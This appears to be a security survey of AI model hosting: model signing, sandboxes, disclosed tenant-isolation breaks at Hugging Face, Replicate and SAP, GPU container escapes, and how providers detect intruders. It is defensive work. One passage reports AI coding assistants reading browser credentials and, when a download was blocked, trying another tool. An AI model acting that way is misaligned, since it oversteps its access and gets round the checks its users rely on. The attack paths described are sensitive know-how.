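*Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher et al., 2025) found that 36% of 200 open-source systems called at least one language model without a fixed version. The study included calls to commercial services such as OpenAI's, where the customer picks a dated version of the model and never downloads it, so the share for downloaded models alone may differ. The researchers also did not measure how many cases their tool missed.

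Pinning can't help if the chosen revision is already harmful. A pinned program may also download something else that has changed. Siddiq and colleagues' automated analysis of custom code on Hugging Face flagged more than 4,400 cases of programs downloading code without checking that it was intact. The advice to pin applies to models, not to the library that loads them, since a team that had pinned Transformers at version 5.2 would have kept the configuration flaw.

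### What a signature proves

A model's signature lets users check who signed it and whether anyone has changed it since. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues at Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer presented the Open Source Security Foundation's common format for these signatures in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (June 2025). Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of a tool that signs and checks models.

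*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), explains how to sign a model's files. The publisher's software computes a hash of each file (a short code that changes if the file does), lists the hashes and signs the list. The user's software checks the signature, computes the hashes again and compares them with the list. If the hub or anyone else has altered a file, the hashes won't match.

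CoSAI advises users to check the signature right after downloading the model and, ideally, again just before loading it. A single check after the download would leave a gap like the one in Diffusers, because someone could alter the files on disk before the library reads them.

Because an attacker can sign a harmful model, users still have to decide which signers they trust. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), publishers often sign only some files, such as the weights, and rarely sign a whole release on open hubs, where people treat configuration files and templates as editable. This omission is serious because the Transformers attack needed only a configuration file.

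NVIDIA signs all of its own models in its NGC catalogue. OpenSSF has helped build a prototype that automatically signs models as users upload them to Kaggle, Google's hub. Nobody seems to have measured what share of the models on Hugging Face are signed, or how many users check the signatures.

### Internal mirrors and sandboxes

A company can copy approved models to its own storage, called an internal mirror, and have staff load models only from there. Its security team can inspect each model just once, because later changes on the hub won't affect the copy. The team can also set rules for which models it accepts. CoSAI's examples include trusting only certain signers and refusing pickle files.

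The mirror's safety depends on the inspection, however. Two of the Diffusers variants worked because the library skipped its check on local copies, so a company with a mirror could have had less protection than someone who downloaded models directly. The Hacker News reported that the maintainers advised users who couldn't upgrade to look through local copies for unexpected Python files before loading them. An attacker who breaks into the mirror could also replace the models there.

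A sandbox limits the damage if harmful code runs. Pluto Security recommends loading models in an isolated container that has no credentials, no outbound network access and very limited access to files. Harmful code running there can reach little data and can't send it out. Blocking the network could also have prevented the Transformers attack, because the library had to download the harmful code while loading the model.

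Sandboxes take work to set up because engineers have to download the files in a separate step, and a model in daily use still needs some way to receive data and return answers. Testing a model in a sandbox and then running it outside is less safe than keeping it inside, because some malicious files can detect a test machine.

Siddiq and colleagues found that none of the five hubs they studied fully sandboxed custom code while loading it. Some managed platforms restrict remote code instead, and developers complain that they can't deploy models that need it. There seem to be no figures on how many companies use internal mirrors or sandboxes for models.

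### Warning people who already have the files

Removing a repository from a hub does not delete the copies people have already downloaded. Libraries keep downloaded models in a local cache, and harmful code there can run each time someone loads the model, without further contact with the hub. According to Pluto Security, the fake OpenAI repository of May 2026 was downloaded more than 200,000 times in under 18 hours.

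Hubs do not appear to warn people who downloaded a repository that later turned out to be harmful. Siddiq and colleagues compared the protections at the five hubs as of October 2025 and listed scans, badges, warnings on web pages and prompts before loading, but no such notices. One obstacle is that anyone can download most public models from Hugging Face without an account, so the company often has no contact details for the people who downloaded them.

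Warnings work better for ordinary software libraries than for models because projects usually list their libraries in standard files. GitLab, for example, offers a tool that uses these files to find projects with a vulnerable version of Diffusers. By contrast, *Software Dependencies 2.0* found that 59% of the 401 projects it studied named their models only in the source code, and 21% listed all of them in documentation or configuration files. If Hugging Face published a list of harmful repositories it had removed, many companies would have to search their own code to find out whether they had used one.

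## Keeping customers apart on shared machines

Scanners miss some harmful models, so a provider that runs customers' models will sooner or later run an attacker's code. Tenant isolation determines what that code can reach. In 2024 Wiz published investigations of Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP. Its researchers signed up as customers, ran their own code on each provider's machines and found a way to other customers' data, through a different gap at each company.

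### Hugging Face: credentials from the metadata service

In an account that SC Media dates to April 4, 2024, Wiz said its researchers had uploaded a private copy of a well-known language model to Hugging Face. They had altered the model to run their code when Hugging Face's Inference API loaded it. The code ran in a pod that could contact the node's metadata service, and the credentials from that service let the researchers act as the node. They listed all the pods in the cluster and read the secrets attached to their own pod. Wiz judged this access enough to move further into the cluster and reach other customers' models. Wiz had often found the metadata service open in the same way on Amazon's Kubernetes product, where this was a common default.

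The researchers then tried Spaces, which hosts customers' apps. Finished apps ran under tight restrictions, but the system that built their containers also ran customers' code, with fewer restrictions. From the build system, the researchers could connect to the internal registry that stored many customers' finished containers. A build was not restricted to its own customer's containers, so they could have read or overwritten any of them. Hugging Face would then have run the altered version as if the customer had supplied it.

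Hugging Face announced that it had resolved all the issues and more strictly separated the areas where models run. It still accepted pickle files but did not rule out banning them later. Neither company disclosed when Wiz reported the flaws or whether anyone else had used them. Hugging Face became a customer for Wiz's monitoring products, so Wiz has a commercial reason to stress such risks. However, all three providers confirmed its findings by fixing the flaws.

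### Replicate: a queue shared by every customer

Replicate runs models that customers upload as containers. The researchers' container could not easily escape to the node and had no credentials for the cluster. However, its pod also contained a trusted program, which Replicate calls "director", that passes requests to the model and returns its answers. Containers in one pod share a network, which development teams often overlook, according to Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models*. The researchers' container had privileges to inspect and alter traffic on that network, and director's traffic was unencrypted.

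Director was connected to a database that held a queue of requests from many customers. The researchers didn't have the database's password, but director had already logged in, and they could insert their own commands into its open connection. To avoid touching real customers' data, they diverted a request they had sent from a second account of their own. They received the prompt and the model's answer, and showed that they could change the answer before the user saw it.

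Wiz reported the flaw in January 2024. In *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, Replicate staff members nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke (2024) explained that the company had known it needed to encrypt this traffic but thought network isolation gave it more time. It had missed that the two containers shared a network. Replicate started working on encryption, but Wiz suggested a quicker fix, removing the container's network privileges. Replicate did so within a day, on February 2, and finished encrypting the traffic on February 20.

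Replicate found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. That is only partly reassuring, because commands inserted into director's connection would have looked like director's own.

### SAP AI Core: internal services without a login

SAP AI Core customers store credentials for their own cloud accounts on the platform so that training jobs can fetch data. The platform is designed to run customers' code, and SAP had restricted that code in two ways. All traffic for a customer's pod had to pass through a proxy, which blocked almost every connection. An admission controller, which checks each new pod's settings and refuses dangerous ones, stopped customers from running as root (the user with full control of a system).

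Wiz's *SAPwned* describes two settings that the admission controller failed to refuse. One let a customer's container see into the proxy and read its access token. The other let the customer's code run under the proxy's own user identity, which the traffic rules exempted. The researchers could then connect to SAP's internal network, where they found several services that asked for no login:

- A log server revealed Amazon keys, which opened a store of logs from SAP's services and customers' pods.
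- Six file shares held code and training data, sorted by customer.
- An installation server for the cluster revealed passwords that allowed reading and changing SAP's internal containers and software packages. It also accepted new software from anyone, and the researchers used it to give themselves cluster administrator rights.

An administrator could read every customer's models and datasets, along with the credentials customers had stored for Amazon, Microsoft and SAP database accounts. An attacker could have used those credentials to break into those accounts, which were outside the AI platform.

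Wiz reported the flaws on January 25, 2024. SAP released a first fix and replaced the exposed secrets on February 16, but Wiz bypassed the fix twelve days later using two new flaws. SAP had fixed everything by May 15, and Wiz published its findings on July 17. SAP acknowledged the fixes on its website, and Wiz stated that no customer data was compromised. In Wiz's view, requiring logins on the internal services could have reduced a complete takeover to a minor incident.

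### Escapes through GPU software

In the detailed accounts, none of these attacks depended on a flaw in the container software. Wiz turned to that software next, because providers often let different customers' containers share a GPU. A container can't normally use the machine's GPU, so most providers install the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which connects the two. The toolkit runs on the host (the machine outside the container) with high privileges and handles files the customer supplies.

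The first flaw, CVE-2024-0132, was a time-of-check to time-of-use bug like the one in Diffusers. Ben-Sasson and Riancho explained that the toolkit checked a list of file locations once and then attached the files one after another. Attaching one file could change where the next location led, so a specially made container could gain access to the host's entire file system, and an attacker could then take control of the machine. Wiz reported the flaw to NVIDIA on September 1, 2024, and NVIDIA released a fix on September 26.

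Wiz later explained that it had withheld the technical details for months to give cloud companies time to update. The fix was incomplete, according to Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data*, and the bypass has its own identifier, CVE-2025-23359.

Ben-Sasson and Riancho tested the flaw on commercial services. At Replicate they escaped to the node, found the password for the central queue and reached the same database as before. Encrypting the traffic could not stop an intruder who had the password. At DigitalOcean, a cloud company, one node held Kubernetes credentials for a cluster of more than 700 nodes, and these credentials gave access to models, source code and customers' secrets. In the abstract of their talk, reposted by cysecstream (2026), they say that all the major AI platforms they tested were susceptible, but they name only these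 two.

A second route appeared in 2025. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* traces CVE-2025-23266 to a helper program that the toolkit runs on the host with full privileges while it prepares a container. The helper accepted settings from the customer's container, and an attacker could use one of those settings to make the helper run any code they chose. The Hacker News (2025) reports a severity score of 9.0 out of 10 for the flaw. Wiz submitted the flaw to NVIDIA at a hacking contest on May 17, and NVIDIA published its bulletin on July 15.

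On July 1, 2026, NVIDIA disclosed another timing flaw in the toolkit. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) lists every version up to 1.19.0 as affected and gives the flaw a severity score of 8.5. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* recommends no workaround, so operators have to install version 1.19.1. The toolkit has had serious flaws three years in a row, and providers should expect more.

### Leaks through the GPU itself

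Updating the toolkit does not fix weaknesses in the chips. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) attacked an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a card found in workstations and some cloud servers. They used Rowhammer, in which a program reads certain rows of memory so rapidly that bits flip in the rows beside them. They flipped bits in the tables that record which program may use which part of the GPU's memory, and so gained access to all of it. They copied another program's encryption keys and model weights, and cut a model's accuracy from as much as 80% to zero. They also gained root access to the host.

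The researchers assumed that error-correcting memory, which would have interfered with the attack, was off. They found two cloud providers that rented such cards with it off by default. Turning it on slows the card by up to 10% and uses about 6% of its memory. The researchers did not test the larger data-centre GPUs that use a different type of memory. Nobody had yet demonstrated Rowhammer on those, but judging by NVIDIA's security notice, several generations of its GPUs may be affected. Google paid the researchers $600, and NVIDIA replied that it might update the notice.

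Those larger GPUs have a feature, Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), that divides one card into partitions for different users. Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, found in October that partitions on NVIDIA's GH200 still share the counters and driver used to move data between the main processor's memory and the GPU's. A program in one partition can measure small delays caused by activity in another. The researchers could identify a neighbour's language model with about 90% accuracy and estimate the length of its prompts to within 4.6 tokens on average (a token is a word or part of a word).

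The researchers could not read the prompts. NVIDIA does not consider the leak a security issue because it reveals only coarse information and, NVIDIA says, customers who don't trust each other do not share the connection involved. The researchers reply that their attack doesn't require sharing that connection. For most customers, the leak matters much less than a container escape, which exposes the data itself.

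### Stronger sandboxes

After the toolkit flaws, Wiz's main advice was to stop relying on containers alone and add at least one stronger barrier. Ben-Sasson and Riancho named two such barriers, virtual machines and safer container technology such as gVisor.

gVisor, made by Google, stands between a container and the host's kernel. It intercepts most of the container's system calls and handles them itself, so an attacker has fewer chances to exploit a flaw in the kernel. Each container gets its own copy. The price is slower system calls, which matters most for programs that constantly read files or use the network. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) points to a remaining gap: containers started from the same image may still share files on the host, and the time it takes to read those files can leak information between them.

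A virtual machine has its own kernel, and the processor stops it from reading the memory of the host or other virtual machines. To escape, an attacker needs a flaw in the software that runs the virtual machines, which is much smaller than a full operating system. Some providers use very small virtual machines that start quickly and leave out most features.

GPUs make it harder to keep customers apart. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a laboratory whose researchers rejected small virtual machines partly because some of their virtual machines needed direct access to a GPU, known as passthrough. Passthrough lets the GPU read and write memory directly, so isolation also depends on separate hardware that checks each request. According to the same paper, cloud companies avoid passthrough for untrusted customers, but *MaLV-OS* (2025) describes it as the main technique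 in public clouds. *MaLV-OS* is probably more reliable on this point because it is about cloud virtualisation.

The choice of sandbox also matters for the toolkit flaws. In 2025 the vulnerable helper program ran outside the container, so a sandbox around the container alone might not have stopped an escape. If the toolkit runs inside a virtual machine with a single tenant, an escape from the container leads only to that virtual machine, which holds only that tenant's data.

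These measures would have done little to stop the 2024 attacks on Hugging Face and SAP, because the researchers' code reached what it needed over the network. A sandboxed program can do the same if the network allows it.

### Separate machines for each tenant

Giving each tenant its own machine stops one tenant from reading another's data after a container escape and prevents leaks through a shared GPU.

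Passthrough is also the most expensive barrier, because one virtual machine takes the whole GPU and the customer pays for all of it. *MaLV-OS* gives a price of at least $32.77 an hour for an Amazon machine with eight A100 GPUs. According to *GPU-Virt-Bench* (2025), a running model may use only 60 to 80% of a GPU's computing capacity. At that price, the unused 20 to 40% would cost about $57,000 to $115,000 a year per machine. Small models and demonstration apps waste far more, because they may sit idle most of the day.

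Providers therefore have a strong reason to share machines among customers, and *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes a basic trade-off between dense sharing and provable isolation. A reasonable compromise is to reserve separate machines for customers who upload their own code. Sharing is less dangerous among customers who only send text to the provider's own models, because they can't run programs on those machines.

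Giving customers separate machines does not keep them apart if they still share something else. Replicate's customers would have used the same queue even if each had had their own machine, and SAP's file shares were open to anyone on the internal network.

### Metadata service restrictions

Wiz recommended closing the gap at Hugging Face by using version 2 of Amazon's metadata service with a "hop limit", which caps how many network steps a reply can travel. With a limit of one, a reply reaches programs on the machine itself but not those in ordinary containers, which are a step further away. The restriction adds almost no overhead, but engineers first have to find any containers that relied on the machine's credentials and give them their own.

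It is needed against more than hostile uploads. In April 2026 GitHub published details of a flaw in LMDeploy, a program for serving models, that let outsiders make the server fetch any address they chose. Sysdig, a security company that runs decoy servers to observe attackers, recorded the first attempt to exploit it less than 13 hours later. Over eight minutes, the attacker used the program's image loader to probe the metadata service and internal databases.

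A hop limit does not help after a container escape, since the intruder is then on the machine itself. It also fails for containers that use the machine's own network connection, as some monitoring tools do.

### Rules that refuse privileged containers

An admission controller can reject containers configured with root access, raw network access or access to the host's files. It would have stopped the attack on Replicate, which depended on network privileges that a model doesn't need. Replicate removed those privileges from every model container in less than a day, so the change took little effort there. On other platforms, some customers' jobs may legitimately need a setting that the rules forbid.

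SAP's controller blocked every obviously dangerous option that the researchers tried, but they bypassed it with two less obvious ones. A scanner's denylist has the same weakness. A provider can avoid it by letting customers change only a few settings that it has examined and fixing the rest itself. This would not have stopped the NVIDIA escapes, because they needed only an ordinary container with GPU access.

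### Narrow service roles

Stolen credentials are of little use to an attacker if their role permits only what one program needs. SAP's installation server could create pods with full control of the cluster, so anyone who could send it instructions had that control. At DigitalOcean, credentials on a single node gave access to much of the platform.

The main burden of narrowing roles is staff time. Engineers have to work out what each program needs and revise the list when the program changes, and a role that is too narrow causes failures that customers notice. Some roles also can't be narrowed beyond a certain point. Replicate's director had to use the shared queue to do its job, so the company could have made that role safer only by redesigning the queue, for example by giving each customer a separate one.

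### Scoped registry credentials

Wiz advised Hugging Face to require a login for its internal container registry and to limit access. Limiting access matters more, because a build system needs a valid login to store its output, and an attacker who controls the build can use that login. The provider has to issue a separate scoped credential for each build, which works only for one customer's containers and preferably expires when the build ends.

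Many registries don't even require a login. Of the unprotected registries that Trend Micro's *Silent Sabotage* found on the internet, roughly 70% (6,259) let strangers upload altered containers. Some of the registries held AI models.

Scoping credentials fails if an attacker obtains one with wider powers. SAP's installation server stored passwords that an attacker could have used to change SAP's internal containers, so careful scoping for customers' builds would not have protected those containers.

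### Logins on internal services

Engineers sometimes leave internal services without a login because they expect a firewall or proxy to keep outsiders out. At SAP, one failure in that barrier exposed everything behind it. If each service requires a login, an attacker has to find a new flaw or steal a new credential at every step, and the provider can detect failed attempts.

Someone has to distribute and replace all these credentials, and older software may not support them well. A login protects little if the traffic is unencrypted, as Replicate learned. Encrypting the traffic can't protect a password stored in plain text on the same node as a customer's container.

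### Egress control

Egress control limits which outside addresses a machine can contact, so harmful code can't easily fetch more tools or send out stolen data. The provider has to maintain a list of permitted addresses, and some customers will complain, because models may download files when they start and training jobs fetch data from elsewhere.

The three investigations also show how data can still leave. At Hugging Face, the researchers first used a direct connection to their own server, which egress control would have blocked. They then altered the model so that its ordinary answers contained the results of their commands, and no provider can block ordinary answers. At Replicate, customers could have the platform notify an address of their choice when an answer was ready. The researchers changed that address, and the platform itself sent the diverted prompts out.

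SAP restricted its customers' traffic with a proxy that ran in the same pod as their code. Enforcing the limits outside the pod, on the node or the network, would be safer because customers' settings can't affect them there.

### What official guidance asks for

Government and industry guidance supports most of these measures in principle but rarely describes them in this much detail. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, published in April 2024 by the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies abroad, recommends running models in hardened containers or virtual machines and setting firewalls to allow only listed connections. It is mainly for organisations that run someone else's AI system on their own premises or in a private cloud, where the people sharing a machine are colleagues. Allowing either containers or virtual machines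 is too loose for a provider that puts unrelated customers on the same machine.

The US standards agency is working on more specific advice. In January 2026, NIST (2026) released an outline of security controls for organisations that use predictive AI, such as systems that forecast machine breakdowns. Its most concrete advice is about service roles: each training pipeline and model service should have its own identity, restricted to the datasets, models and computing resources it needs. The outline also covers data theft, but mainly theft through a model's answers, so it is little help with egress control. Process isolation and system partitioning, the controls closest to tenant isolation, appear only in a list of possible additions.

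NIST planned to publish full drafts of the first two volumes by the end of June 2026. In late October, the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed only a concept paper and the outline. (The new name follows a September executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage.) A volume for AI developers is due later in the series. A separate NIST draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, organises its advice by the results an organisation should achieve and does not prescribe a particular barrier.

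The European standards body ETSI adopted its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) in December 2025. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) presents it as a set of minimum requirements for everyone in the AI supply chain, across the whole life of a system. Because the baseline is so broad, it has to stay general about shared machines. ETSI has also been working on a document much more relevant to shared machines, which ETSI (2025) described as the essential requirements for the platform that hosts AI applications.

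The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, published its AI Controls Matrix in July 2025. It builds on the group's general list of cloud controls, which already required providers to separate tenants from one another but did not prescribe a method.

For settings such as the hop limit, then, engineers learn more from cloud companies' manuals and published accounts of break-ins than from the standards. The standards are more useful to customers, who can ask a provider how it meets the general requirement.

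### The barriers applied to the three attacks

The table gives estimates of whether each barrier would have stopped the attacks as Wiz carried them out. "In place" means the provider already had the barrier and Wiz got around it.

| Barrier | Hugging Face | Replicate | SAP AI Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger sandbox | No: the code used the network | Only if it also separated the model from director | No: the code used the network |
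| Separate machine per tenant | Partly: the machine's credentials still worked in the shared cluster | No: customers would still share the queue | No: customers would still share internal services |
| Metadata service restriction | Yes for the inference service, no for the registry | No: the attack didn't use the service | No: the attack didn't use the service |
| Rules against privileged containers | No: the pod needed no special privileges | Yes, by refusing network privileges | In place, but missed two settings |
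| Narrow service roles | Partly: fewer secrets within reach | No: director needed the queue | Partly: less power for the installation server |
| Scoped registry credentials | Yes for the registry, no for the inference service | No: the attack didn't use a registry | Partly: less damage from stolen passwords |
| Login on internal services | Only together with scoped credentials | In place, but the connection was unencrypted | Yes, for most of the damage |
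| Egress control | Partly: answers could still carry data | No: the platform itself sent the data | In place, but inside the customer's pod |

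## Signals on the provider's own servers

Barriers between tenants sometimes fail, so a provider also has to detect intruders who get past them. It can monitor the processes on its worker machines and the requests to its clusters and cloud accounts, but intruders mostly do things that engineers and ordinary programs do too. Cunningham and Feffer (2026), in *Context to Confidence*, call such an action an "ambiguous technique", because the usual records of it don't show whether the intent was malicious. They work for MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains widely used catalogues of attacks. Their method ranks logs by how precise, noisy and prompt they are, and by how hard it is for an attacker to avoid leaving a trace in them. A provider that can't keep every log can use the ranking to choose which ones to keep.

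### Processes on worker machines

A worker is a machine or container that does one repetitive job, such as converting uploaded datasets. An endpoint sensor is a monitoring program on the machine that logs each program that starts, what program started it, which files it opens and which network addresses it contacts.

The security software company Elastic advises providers to list the workers that read untrusted datasets or models and to investigate any unexpected program those workers start. A worker that converts files rarely needs a shell (a program for running typed commands) or a download tool, but both are useful to an intruder. An unexpected shell can still be harmless, because some libraries run helper programs through one and engineers open one to find a fault.

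A program reading a credential file is a weaker signal, because any program that talks to the cluster has to read its own token. Searching many files for passwords is more suspicious, as is collecting them from environment variables (settings a program receives when it starts).

AI coding assistants have made even this behaviour more common. The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Found Triggering Endpoint Security Rules Built to Catch Attackers* (2026) describes a week of data that the security company Sophos collected in June. Access to credentials made up 56.2% of the assistants' activity that Sophos's software blocked. In one case, an assistant unlocked a browser's saved login data, almost certainly to automate the browser for its user. When Sophos's software blocked another assistant's download, the assistant tried a second tool, as a human intruder might. The data came from Windows computers,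 so it is more relevant to the machines a provider's engineers use than to its servers.

The sensor also logs the first time a machine contacts an unusual address. A new software version or data source can trigger this log entry, and an attacker can avoid it by sending data through a popular public website. Some rules also require the program to have encoded data just before connecting, because encoding can disguise stolen files. But Elastic's *GenAI Process Performing Encoding/Chunking Prior to Network Activity* warns that ordinary data processing can also involve encoding data before connecting.

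Signals based on novelty are less useful on a busy platform, and new programs appear constantly on the servers of a provider that runs customers' containers. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large cloud company and measured how many attacks different detection methods found. One method, which treated any program new to the company as a warning sign, found 70% of the attacks that used new malicious programs, but only 5% once staff were installing 300 harmless new programs a day.

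Stronger sandboxes also hide some of this activity. A sensor on the host can't detect individual processes inside a virtual machine, so the provider needs another sensor inside the machine or has to rely on network traffic.

### Requests to the cluster

An intruder on a worker often tries to read the cluster's secrets next. These requests go through the control plane and appear in the Kubernetes audit log. Elastic recommends alerts when a program lists secrets across the whole cluster or reads several in quick succession. Its other rules cover requests for new identity tokens, checks of what an account is allowed to do, and repeated requests that the cluster refuses.

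Creating a privileged container, or one with access to the host's files, is a more serious sign because it can give the intruder control of the node. An admission controller should refuse most such requests, and the audit log records both the refused requests and any that succeed.

Elastic names few harmless causes for these requests, but others are easy to find. Deployment tools read many secrets when they install a new version, and some monitoring tools need privileged containers. Canale included emergency repairs, product launches and nightly backups in the simulation because they resemble attacks.

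Providers often can't identify an attack from the account name in a log. Elastic points out that when an attacker runs code inside a worker, the resulting requests can carry the worker's own legitimate account name. The provider therefore has to know what each account normally does. A dataset worker that reads two secrets for the first time is worth investigating, even though a deployment tool may read 50 as part of its job.

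### Requests to the cloud account

Using stolen cloud credentials leaves traces in the account's log (CloudTrail on Amazon's cloud). Elastic recommends an alert when a machine's identity is used from a new network, or when one access token is used from several IP addresses. Another rule covers the first time an identity is used to look up which Amazon account it belongs to. Thieves often make this request to find out what they have stolen, but many ordinary scripts make it too.

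A new address means more for a machine than for a person. An engineer may be travelling, but a worker's temporary credentials should normally come from the provider's own network. Even so, moving a service to another region or changing the network's exit point can set off the alert. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends watching for machine identities that behave "like a very fast, very tireless human." (Customers' keys need different signals, because customers can connect from anywhere.)

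Bulk copying is harder to recognise because an account may legitimately need to read a lot of data. In Canale's simulation, some attackers copied whole database tables or sent large volumes of data between sites. Every method that kept false alarms to a manageable number missed these attacks. Canale then added a record of how much each account normally read from each table at each hour of the day, and a similar record for transfers between sites. This found 29 of the 39 cases with no extra false alarms. Records that ignored the hour raised alarms about nightly backups. Canale designed this fix after seeing which attacks the other methods had missed, so it might work less well on new attacks.

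### Alerting on outcomes

A rule can match a particular tool, such as a known malicious file, or a result that the attacker needs, such as possession of a password. Elastic argues for the second kind, based on public accounts of the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. It recommends alerts for four outcomes, which should stay on even when the program responsible is a trusted one:

- A worker or web service starts a shell, a download tool or a decoder.
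- A program collects credentials.
- Someone uses those credentials, for example to log in from an unusual place or read secrets.
- A new program, or one connected with an AI tool, contacts an unusual destination.

An attacker can alter a file or move to a new web address in minutes, and an AI agent can easily try many variations, but it still needs credentials to get from one system to the next. Elastic therefore advises against giving an approved coding assistant or dataset worker a blanket exemption from the rules. A provider can silence a noisy alert, such as one for package installation on the machines that build software, and keep the credential alerts on.

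In Sophos's data, harmless assistants also collect credentials, which is a problem for part of this advice. A stronger signal is a credential that someone collects on one machine and then uses from another, but the provider has to match the sensor's log with the cloud account's log to see it. An attacker can also wait between the two steps, and Elastic acknowledges that sequences are easier to evade than single outcomes. An alert on the use of a credential also comes only after the thief has it.

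Elastic, which sells the detection rules it recommends, matched them to published descriptions of the Hugging Face intrusion and replayed the attack through its software using mock data, not Hugging Face's own logs. The exercise shows that Elastic has rules for most stages of such an attack, but not how many of them would have raised an alert or how many false alarms they would have produced.

### MITRE ATLAS

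Security teams need common names for attacks to compare detection rules from different vendors. Most use MITRE's ATT&CK, a catalogue of how intruders behave on computers, networks and cloud services. MITRE ATLAS extends it to attacks on AI systems, such as corrupting training data or copying a model through its public interface. Both sort attacks into tactics (the attacker's goals) and techniques (ways of reaching them). ATLAS also has case studies and recommended defences.

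MITRE ATLAS grew from 15 tactics and 66 techniques in September 2025 (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025) to 16 tactics and about 101 techniques by May 2026 (CyberDefenders, *MITRE ATLAS*). MITRE now updates the catalogue every month (Cunningham and Dotter, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, 2026). Users can filter techniques by maturity levels such as "feasible", which means that a technique has worked in research.

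A rule's author maps it to ATLAS by adding the identifier of the technique it should detect. For example, Elastic's rule for AI tools that open credential files, *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files*, has T0055, "Unsecured Credentials", among its tags. An analyst who sees the alert can look up the technique and its place in a typical attack. A provider can also use the tags to list the techniques for which it has no rule.

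A tag doesn't prove that a rule works. MITRE CTID, the MITRE centre where Cunningham works, studied 144 rules for Windows and found that tags alone don't show how thoroughly or how well a set of rules covers a technique.

ATLAS is also less important for server monitoring than its name suggests. Elastic mapped the Hugging Face intrusion to seven techniques from ATT&CK and only two from ATLAS. Those two were an attack through the AI supply chain and unsecured credentials, and ATT&CK also lists the second. A provider that monitored only for ATLAS techniques would miss most of what an intruder does after getting in.

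The number of techniques an intruder uses is a weak indicator of how dangerous they are. TechRadar's *The most dangerous attacker of the past year looked completely ordinary* describes an Anthropic study of 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity. The least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The article, by a director at the data company Cribl, argues that the order and timing of the actions matter more. Listing accounts, reading credentials and moving to another machine within a short period is more suspicious than doing the same over several days.

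### Two weak signals instead of one

Suppose, for illustration, that a provider's machines produce 50,000 events a day and its rules wrongly flag 1% of them. Staff would face 500 false alarms a day, and at ten minutes each, checking them would take about 83 hours.

Now suppose that staff investigate only when two alarms occur on one machine within the same hour. A day has 24,000 machine-hours, so each machine-hour has about 0.02 false alarms on average. If the alarms are spread evenly and independent, meaning that one alarm doesn't make another more likely, two will fall in the same machine-hour only about five times a day. Checking those would take less than an hour.

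The length of the window matters a great deal. If a machine qualified by having two alarms on the same day, about 90 would qualify every day by chance.

Requiring two signals also means missing more attacks. If each of two steps in an attack independently has an 80% chance of raising an alarm, both alarms will occur only 64% of the time. The rule also misses attacks in which the two steps are more than an hour apart.

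The weakest assumption here is that false alarms are independent, because one harmless cause often sets off several rules. A new version of a worker might start a download tool and contact a new address within seconds. If only 50 of the 500 false alarms came in pairs like this, they would add 25 investigations a day to the five or so that arise by chance. Two signals are more informative when they come from different logs and have different innocent causes, as with a strange process on a worker and a cloud request from a new network.

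### From signals to an incident

A monitoring system can join signals without a fixed rule about pairs. In one of the methods Canale tested, each machine, account and container has a risk score between 0 and 1. A signal with weight *w* changes a score *r* to

1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*)

Two signals, each with a weight of 0.5, therefore raise the score from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75. The system sends an alert when the score reaches 0.7 and either at least two signals agree or one is strong by itself. The score halves every six hours, so old signals gradually stop counting.

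Canale calculates a signal's weight by dividing its original score by 1 + *f*/10, where *f* is the number of alarms the signal's rule raises a day. A signal with a score of 0.9 has a weight of 0.75 if its rule raises two alarms a day, but 0.09 if it raises 90.

The system also has to match records that belong to the same intruder, who may appear as a container in one log, a node in another and a cloud role in a third. Canale's graph method links identities that occur in the same events and passes part of each signal's weight to neighbouring identities. It makes an exception for identities with more than 150 neighbours, because a service that everyone uses would otherwise link unrelated identities. These links depend on accurate inventories. Without the list of device owners, false alarms rose by 64%.

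The simulation produced about 415,000 events a day from 35 kinds of log. It included 26 types of attack and harmless activity that resembled them. Canale assumed that analysts could handle ten false alarms a day and compared how many attacks each method found within that limit.

| Method | False alarms a day, no limit | Attacks found, no limit | Attacks found within 10 false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
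| Known bad patterns, one event at a time | 4,640 | 73% | 0% |
| Departures from normal behaviour | 317 | 56% | 7% |
| Rules with exceptions for known harmless activity | 62 | 60% | 52% |
| Joined signals, weighted by rarity | 30 | 62% | 49% |
| Joined signals, with the same exceptions | 11 | 63% | 63% |
| Joined signals across linked identities, with the same exceptions | 19 | 71% | 71% |

Of these six methods, matching known patterns found the most attacks without a limit but was useless within it. Much of the improvement came from ordinary maintenance, since rules with good exceptions did slightly better than joined signals without good exceptions. Linking identities helped most with attacks that left traces in several parts of the system, raising the share found from 62% to 81%.

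These are best-case results, as Canale acknowledges, because the simulated company logged everything and had complete inventories. The exceptions and rules also suited the attacks their author had in mind. The best method's detection rate fell from 97% to 30% on ten types of attack added later. When Canale multiplied the staff and traffic by ten, the detection rate of one method within the limit also fell, from 62% to 32%.

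The methods did much worse on real logs. Canale ran them on 58 days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where a team of testers had acted as intruders. The methods detected the testers only once within the limit of ten false alarms a day. The records covered only logins and came without inventories, so a provider with better logs should do better, but it is unlikely to reach 71%.

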